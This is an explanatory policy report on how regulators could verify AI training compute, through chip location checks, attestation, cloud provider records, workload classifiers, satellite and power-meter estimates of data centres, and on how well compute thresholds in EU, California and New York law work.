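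The simulation behind this result covers only the range of costs and detection rates that its authors thought plausible. They also describe serious limitations of signal timing, and they would keep physical inspections for following up suspicious readings. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

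### What a location leaves out

A chip in storage has no power and so cannot reply. If a chip doesn't reply, investigators cannot tell whether it is waiting to be installed, has broken down, is on an isolated network or has been smuggled. IAPS suggests investigating chips that don't reply, which would be manageable only if there were few of them. If 1% of 100,000 registered chips failed to reply, investigators would have to account for 1,000 chips, most of which may have failed to reply for innocent reasons.

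A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. A location check would give the same correct reading in both cases. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent two-fifths of their AI compute through the cloud, and a location check could find all of those chips where their owners said they were.

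### Attestation

For a location check to work, the server has to be sure which chip replied. Attestation provides this assurance by having the chip sign its message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching certificate can then confirm which chip signed it. A signed message can also include information about the chip's condition or the software it is running.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines attestation with location checks. An open-source program that customers install on their servers sends Nvidia readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, but it cannot change how the chips work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations of chips, it uses attestation to confirm that components are genuine and that nobody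 has tampered with their configuration. It also supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without this check.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is free, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 chips. This is about as many as xAI had in its Memphis cluster in July 2024, so the tool covers only a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia has also promised physical inspections after delivery. It has not given a start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not said what will happen to companies that don't comply.

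Attestation is reliable only while the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical possession of a chip might obtain its key. They propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware instead, and their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. It would need to work as well among tens of thousands of nearly identical chips before a regulator could depend on it.

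Even a perfectly secure signature from today's tools would confirm only which chip replied and how it was configured, not which model it was helping to train.

### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering would measure the flow of computation directly, so nobody would have to estimate utilisation.

Ansari reports that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, memory access, power use and data sent between chips. Engineers designed these counters to help find faults, and the chip's owner controls the software that reads them. They could help an honest developer improve its estimate of the compute it used, but a regulator who doubts the developer would have little reason to trust the readings.

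Two other designs aim to be harder to tamper with. One would spread small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, under 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The blocks would back one another up, but all of them would be physically exposed. The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor every instruction and data transfer. This design is easier to protect, but its security depends on a single component, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

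Neither design has a working prototype, and Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the start of 2027, the meters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Regulators would still have to deal with the many older chips without meters.

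As with the hardware method, the metered total for a developer's chips would only be an upper limit on the training compute of any model trained entirely on them, because it would also include inference and work on other models.

### What US law requires

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 9 May 2025. As introduced, it would require "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips", according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

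The committee's version is more flexible. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, a term it defines broadly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that lists periodic inspections at the buyer's site as one option. According to ZDNet Korea, companies' existing security practices can also qualify, and the department could waive some requirements. The bill could therefore become law without requiring any chip to respond to a location check. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would weaken the sampling described above.

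As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Whistleblowers could provide leads about chips that no technical check can reach.

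A binding export rule came into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the reporting as monthly. These reports will give BIS part of what a registry would contain, but only for some buyers in a few countries.

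The rule also covers rented compute. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100 this is about $989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips running all year at 40% utilisation would perform roughly $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. BIS therefore doesn't need anyone to count FLOP to restrict how large a model someone could train on the rented chips.

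However, BIS can only enforce this limit if it knows who the customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. An operator also needs permission if it later wants to use installed chips for restricted customers. The rule doesn't apply inside the US, and McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing there unless the government closes this gap.

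### Objections to tracking

Hoefer argued in May 2025, soon after Cotton introduced the bill, that real-time tracking of chips is not feasible at scale, that it would create new security risks and that honest companies would bear most of the burden. The evidence on feasibility has changed since then. Nvidia now has a tool running on more than 100,000 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

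Part of the disagreement is about what tracking means. The committee's version of the bill requires only occasional checks that a chip is outside China, which would be much easier than following every chip in real time. Hoefer is right that a location means little without its context. He recommends closer checks on customers and resellers instead, and the November export rule takes the same approach. But a seller who has checked a customer carefully still doesn't know whether the chips stayed where they were delivered, so it makes sense to check both customers and chip locations.

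Hoefer warns that attackers could manipulate location features or use them to learn where sensitive chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms such as kill switches, which does not prohibit a company from building one. Still, a signal-timing check does not need a kill switch, and Fleet Intelligence can only read data. The more realistic concern is the collected data, since a central record of where valuable chips are would itself need protection. Trust is also a problem. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having.

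The burden depends largely on what happens after a suspicious reading. Brass and Aarne estimate that the checking system would cost less than $1 million, which is small compared with the value of the chips, but that excludes the staff needed to investigate each chip that doesn't respond. They argue that better checks could reduce the need for export restrictions on whole countries. The November rule is one such restriction, and legitimate buyers in the five countries now need licences partly because BIS cannot easily tell them from smugglers.

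## What can cloud providers and power meters show?

A chip's location reveals little about what the chip is computing. A cloud provider that rents out the chip knows more, because it has to bill the customer and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues argue that the provider can tell from its records what type of job a customer ran and how much computation it took. A developer that owns its data centre has no such third party, so outsiders have to look at the site itself, especially its power supply.

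### What a compute provider records

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five groups, based on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies:

| Data | Examples | What it helps to establish | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, login addresses | Who is renting | Personal data, but providers already collect it |
| Billing | Chip type, number of chips, hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Nothing new to collect |
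| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Type of job, and which chips worked together | Providers already collect it for maintenance |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Operations performed, type of job | Some readings could expose details of the customer's data |
| Job | Code, training data, settings | Which model the job trained, and on what | Provider would have to read confidential material |

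Billing data is the hardest to falsify. A customer may give a false name, but it cannot easily use 10,000 chips without the provider knowing. Customers can alter the cluster and machine readings by changing how their jobs run, though this would probably slow the jobs down.

Providers normally cannot inspect the code and data in a job, and Heim and colleagues think a rule requiring them to do so would be unacceptable. Confidential computing could offer an alternative. It uses a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. H100s have such an area, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this use in commercial data centres.

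### From chips rented to operations performed

Heim and colleagues propose measures of compute that range from the hardware a customer could have used, which they call a theoretical estimate, to the operations the chips performed, which they call an empirical estimate.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The provider can calculate from the bill that the chips performed at most $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, their total at full speed. At a typical utilisation of 20% to 60%, they would have performed between $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the provider cannot tell from the bill alone whether the customer passed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$.

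If the provider also reads the counters on the chips and finds that they averaged 45% of peak speed, the total is about $1.15 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But that total covers everything the customer did. If network records show that 6,000 of the chips exchanged data constantly with one another and never with the other 4,000, the customer was probably running at least two jobs. The larger one would have taken about $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, assuming all the chips were equally busy.

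Even with this information, the provider can't tell whether the 4,000 chips were generating synthetic data for the model being trained on the other 6,000. If they were, that computation would usually count towards the same model under the European Commission's rules. To find out, the provider would have to ask the customer or inspect the job.

Each step in the example gives a tighter estimate but uses more sensitive data. The bill requires no new data collection. Heim and colleagues say that to use the counters and network traffic, providers would need to state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. Power readings are a cruder substitute where a provider cannot read the counters. A machine draws much more power when working than when idle, but power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate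 the readings for each type of hardware.

### What kind of job is it?

Workload classification means working out the type of a job from readings like these. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant level and send data between them in regular patterns, while exchanging little data with the outside internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to communicate with its users all the time.

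Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, using examples from sources such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains machine-level readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on this dataset reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari describes the same 95% as accuracy at identifying AI training, which is a different task and the one a regulator cares about. Heim and colleagues' description is more cautious and therefore safer to rely on.

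Heim and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They also used few hardware configurations. Finally, an error rate of 5% may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything, either, whereas a customer that wants to avoid a reporting duty has a reason to disguise its training.

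In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce can reveal hidden training. They recorded nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. They then spent five rounds designing disguises for training jobs and improving the classifier in response. On the hardest disguised jobs, its accuracy was between 43% and 87% when that kind of disguise was not in its training data.

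The classifier detected at least 90% of the jobs in 15 of the 20 families of disguise, but an evader would choose from the other five. The experiments also used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many.

When hidden training is rare, the false-positive rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of these declarations are false. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised workloads, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten. It would also flag about 30 of the 990 honest jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A provider could still use such a tool to decide which customers to question. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which providers ask customers to declare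 what they are running, check the declarations automatically and follow up on the doubtful ones.

### Who is the customer?

"Know-your-customer" checks would require compute providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must before handling large sums. Heim and colleagues think such checks are feasible because very few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each one thoroughly. In finance, stricter checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners.

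To measure how much compute one customer controls, a cloud provider needs to know who owns the companies renting its chips. If five companies each rent 2,000 chips, the provider sees five medium-sized customers. If it learns that the same person owns all five, it can add up their chip-hours and treat them as one customer with 10,000 chips. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at any code or data.

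Identity checks are only as reliable as the documents they use. Customers can falsify much of the information that providers collect by default, such as billing addresses and login locations. Heim and colleagues also warn that the checks must comply with the privacy laws of each country where a provider operates, so they recommend common standards.

### Where the records stop

Many leading developers own their data centres or have an exclusive arrangement with a company that does. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own computing power as a compute provider, so it could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal. A regulator would then get the same kinds of records, but from the company under examination. The technical readings have the same weakness, because an owner controls all the software that reports them, whereas a cloud customer cannot change the readings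 its provider takes from the host machine. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their results apply to owners only if hardware protections stop the owner from switching off the readings or inserting false ones.

Customers can also divide their work between providers, as in the earlier example of two bills for $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP each. For this reason, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the speed of computation as well as the total. In that example, the developer might use 6,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days at one provider and then for 30 days at the other. Each provider could then tell that its customer had enough chips to pass the EU's threshold in about seven weeks, even though the customer left after about four weeks.

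Recording speed works less well if the developer uses several small clusters at once, because none of them looks fast. Providers would then have to share records with one another or send them to a common authority, and recognise that the customers were connected. For checking international agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's many apparently separate customers might all be working for one actor.

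A government's power to demand records is also largely limited to its own jurisdiction. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American compute providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered a foreign company just for renting out computing power from its own data centre. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with weaker rules.

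### Finding data centres from above

Satellite images can reveal data centres whose owners report nothing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch identifies them. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have rows of large fans on the roof or beside the building. These sites also tend to have backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, a combination that distinguishes them from warehouses and factories.

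The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each can remove from the number and size of its fans, and allow for heat from other equipment:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

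Estimates based on cooling equipment can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. They now expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They tuned their cooling model using sites where they had other evidence, so it may be less accurate at sites without any.

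In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database prioritizes large sites, so the capacity it misses is not necessarily hidden. But smaller sites are harder to find, and some large ones have no visible cooling fans.

### How much computing power does Colossus 2 have?

Colossus 2 is a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its IT power at about 946 MW in November 2026, slightly more than San Diego's average electricity demand. Estimating the site's computing capacity from this figure requires knowing how many chips that power can run and how fast they are.

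An observer who knew only the power would have to assume a type of chip, for example that all the chips are H100s. An eight-chip H100 machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip.

The other assumption is that they are Blackwell chips, which is what the site actually contains. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a stock-market filing by SpaceX that lists about 440,000 of them in three stages, and estimates that their servers draw 830 MW. With the same 14% added, that is about 2.15 kilowatts per chip. The results for 946 MW are:

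| | If all chips were H100s | With Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.45 kW | 2.15 kW |
| Number of chips | 650,000 | 440,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (8-bit) | $2.0 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s | $5.0 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed of the site (8-bit) | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s |

The wrong assumption gives about 50% too many chips and about 40% too little computing power. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site's peak speed could be from $0.9 \times 10^{21}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, more than a threefold range. With 16-bit numbers, these speeds would be about half as high.

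The 946 MW figure also depends on more than satellite images. It is the 830 MW of server power plus 14%, and the 830 MW is based largely on the company's own filing. Independent evidence supports it, since the cooling equipment suggests about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW.

As with xAI's older cluster in Memphis, even a rough estimate is enough to show that the site could train a model above the EU's threshold. If the whole site worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, it would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about seven and a half hours at the low end of the range and a little over two hours at the high end. A much smaller data centre of 100 MW, using the same chips, would need about 30 hours, and Epoch AI finds sites below roughly that size difficult to track.

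Power is a worse guide to computing capacity when the type of chip is in doubt, as it often is in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has an estimated 170 MW of IT power, or 18% of the figure for Colossus 2. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. For another Huawei site, in Wuhu, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* record that a single revision in November 2026 cut the estimated computing capacity by 45% but the estimated power by only 1%, because the analysts had changed their view of which chips were inside.

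### What a large power supply doesn't reveal

The figures for Colossus 2 describe what the site could do, but a data centre does not always run at full capacity. Epoch AI also notes that one site may run many jobs for several users. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. For many other sites, the agreements between owners and users are secret, so an outsider may not know which developers use them.

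An electricity meter shows how much power a site draws, but total consumption is a poor sign of training because scientific simulations and chatbot services can keep the same kinds of chips busy for weeks. A training run can also be too small to notice in a site's total. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or less than 0.02 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power.

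### Can a meter recognise training?

Changes in power draw over a few seconds are more informative than the total. In April 2026, Ansari found that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Researchers have since published false-alarm rates, but only for a single chip and for a simulated data centre.

The chip-level work uses a probe clamped around the cables that supply a GPU. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't falsify its readings through software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before. Training was especially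 recognisable when the software updated the model's parameters, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data to and from memory and its power use briefly dips. When the researchers disguised the training, they could still detect most of it, and the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the opposite approach, which requires no examples of training. The inspector records the supply current of the operator's own chip during permitted work, then flags anything that differs. On one H200, this wrongly flagged 0.6% of the five-second samples taken while the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those taken while it was idle. As a continuous monitor, which raises an alarm only after several suspicious samples, the method found all 188 periods of hidden training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours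 of permitted work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be an excellent result for one chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate itself is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. An inspector could also reduce the problem by monitoring a sample of chips or looking for many alarms at once. But the experiment used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and the method depends on inspectors recording all the permitted work without the operator slipping training into the recording.

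Metering a whole building's power supply would be much cheaper than putting probes on thousands of chips. During a large training run, the chips tend to work in step, computing at high power and then exchanging results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations with no attempt at concealment, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings.

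A day contains 288 such recordings, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the evidence from many recordings, and their combined test gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large training run. Concealment was possible, but training a small model to the same standard then took 93% to 267% more compute.

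All the power data in these tests came from a mathematical model, which assumes that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the fluctuations on unchanged. There appears to be no published false-positive rate from a meter at a working data centre. The real rate could differ considerably from the simulated one, because the method detects a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other repetitive computing jobs, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and even a power controller can produce a similar one.

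## When does a compute threshold work with the measurements available?

A compute threshold can work without an exact count of a training run's compute, because a regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below the threshold. It also assumes that models above the threshold are more capable than those below it, an assumption that has become harder to defend since lawmakers chose the current figures.

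### How much error a threshold can tolerate

Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is roughly the largest disagreement between the hardware and parameter methods. If the estimate is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the true figure is between $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $8 \times 10^{25}$, so the model is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ even at the low end. If the estimate is $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, the true figure is between $0.65 \times 10^{25}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{25}$, and the regulator cannot tell whether the model is above the threshold.

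More generally, if estimates can be wrong by a factor of $k$ and the threshold is $T$, a regulator cannot classify any model whose estimate is between $T/k$ and $T \times k$. The width of this band depends on who is estimating and what they know:

| Estimate | Possible error | Too close to $10^{25}$ FLOP to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer within the European Commission's tolerance | 30% | $0.77 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ |
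| Either counting method, if they disagree by a lot | Factor of 2 | $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Outsider who knows only the number and type of chips | Factor of about 2.4 | $0.4 \times 10^{25}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |

The model estimated at $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is in all three bands, so even a developer that met the Commission's standard of accuracy could not tell whether the model exceeds the threshold.

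Developers at the frontier pass through these bands quickly. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The top of the factor-of-two band is four times the bottom, so a developer whose training compute grows at that rate crosses it in about a year. Doubtful cases are more likely among developers some way behind the frontier, or among those that deliberately stop just below the threshold. If a company says it used $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, an outsider will rarely have enough evidence to disprove this.

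Disagreement about what to count can matter more than measurement error. As the synthetic data example showed, two reasonable definitions can give totals that differ more than fourfold for the same phase of training. A regulator can remove that uncertainty by writing a clearer rule, without better measurement tools.

### The thresholds in force

Lawmakers use compute thresholds mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Three laws matter most here:

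| Law | Compute line | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP for systemic risk | The Commission can add models below the line, and providers can contest their classification | In force |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | The same revenue test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

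The European Commission's much lower figure for identifying general-purpose models, $10^{23}$ FLOP, is only a guideline.

The EU legally presumes that a model above its $10^{25}$ line has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler explain that a provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the line as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users. The EU can therefore correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions.

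SB 53 has a stricter definition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, gives the law's definition of a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law applies from the start of training if the developer intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

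New York's RAISE Act originally covered models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then adopted California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

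None of these compute thresholds appears to have changed by December 2026, but more laws are coming. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US has had no federal threshold since January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order that had set one at $10^{26}$ operations. Several bills in Congress would create mandatory duties, but none has become law, according to Tam in *United States*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Representative Trahan released a new version of one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum standard, and California announced further safety proposals.

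By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether it is covered. Compute does well on the last criterion because a developer can calculate a planned run's total in advance. Compute is much harder for outsiders to verify, at least for models near the threshold.

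### Does more compute mean more capability?

The best evidence for a link between training compute and capability comes from scaling laws. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly went with lower error at predicting the next piece of text. Heim and Koessler add that this makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because at any given level of technology, a developer that uses less compute will usually get a weaker model.

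However, regulators care about what a model can do, which is only loosely related to its prediction error. Erben and colleagues say compute is a weak predictor of a model's average score across many tasks and an unreliable one for any single task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early large language model. Smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear partly because answers are scored as simply right or wrong. But that score is the one that matters in many tasks, so regulators still can't use scaling laws to work out how much compute a particular dangerous ability will take.

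Small models can also do well at a narrow task. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Specialised training on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% more compute. Smaller models still seem less flexible across subjects, so this is better evidence against thresholds for specific abilities than against thresholds for general-purpose models.

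By the same reasoning, thresholds are less suitable for specialised fields such as biology, where tools like AlphaFold 2 need so little compute that a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler add that data quality matters much more for these tools, and that little research exists on how their abilities grow with compute.

### Hooker's critique

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce real risks. As Erben and colleagues summarise her case, smaller models often outperform larger ones, and the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. Nobody has given a clear scientific reason for setting the threshold at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$. Training compute also doesn't account for data quality or better training techniques, and a fixed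 threshold may soon be out of date.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model because the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds. This is a good answer for the EU if someone notices the smaller model and tests it. It doesn't apply in California, where a model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is.

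They respond to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a threshold meant only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models doesn't require proof that models become dangerous at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Regulators can choose whatever number currently picks out those models. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that Hooker pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, since both the EU and the US mostly used them to decide which models to examine. But regulators would have to update such a threshold as the frontier advances, so Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers still applies to the laws as written.

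### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

A fixed threshold goes out of date mainly because algorithms become more efficient. As researchers find better model designs and training methods, developers need less compute to reach the same performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or a gain of about 2.5 times a year ($2^{12/9} \approx 2.5$). Epoch AI estimates a gain of roughly three to six times a year, with wide uncertainty, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, have argued for higher figures.

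The differences between these rates build up quickly. Take a capability that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 3 times | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 6 times | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |

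After two years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of almost six. This uncertainty is larger than the error in counting a single run's compute, and better counting would not reduce it.

Efficiency is hard to measure because someone has to train comparable models with old and new methods. Erben and colleagues say that doing this at frontier scale is too expensive and suggest that regulators could pay for targeted experiments. The result also depends on the measure of performance. A new method might halve the compute needed to reach a given prediction error but make much more or less difference to a model's ability to write software. Progress can also come in sudden breakthroughs, so a yearly average may be a poor guide to the next six months.

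### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers have also changed how they spend compute. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was about 14%, so they advised regulators to count only pre-training. That advice is outdated now that DeepSeek has spent about 20% on post-training for R1, and SB 53 now explicitly counts reinforcement learning.

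Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning does not make total training compute track capability as it once did, because a unit of compute may improve a model much more in one phase of training than in another. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less training compute. A threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. A threshold below both would have covered both, which is a reason to set thresholds well below the compute used in the largest runs.

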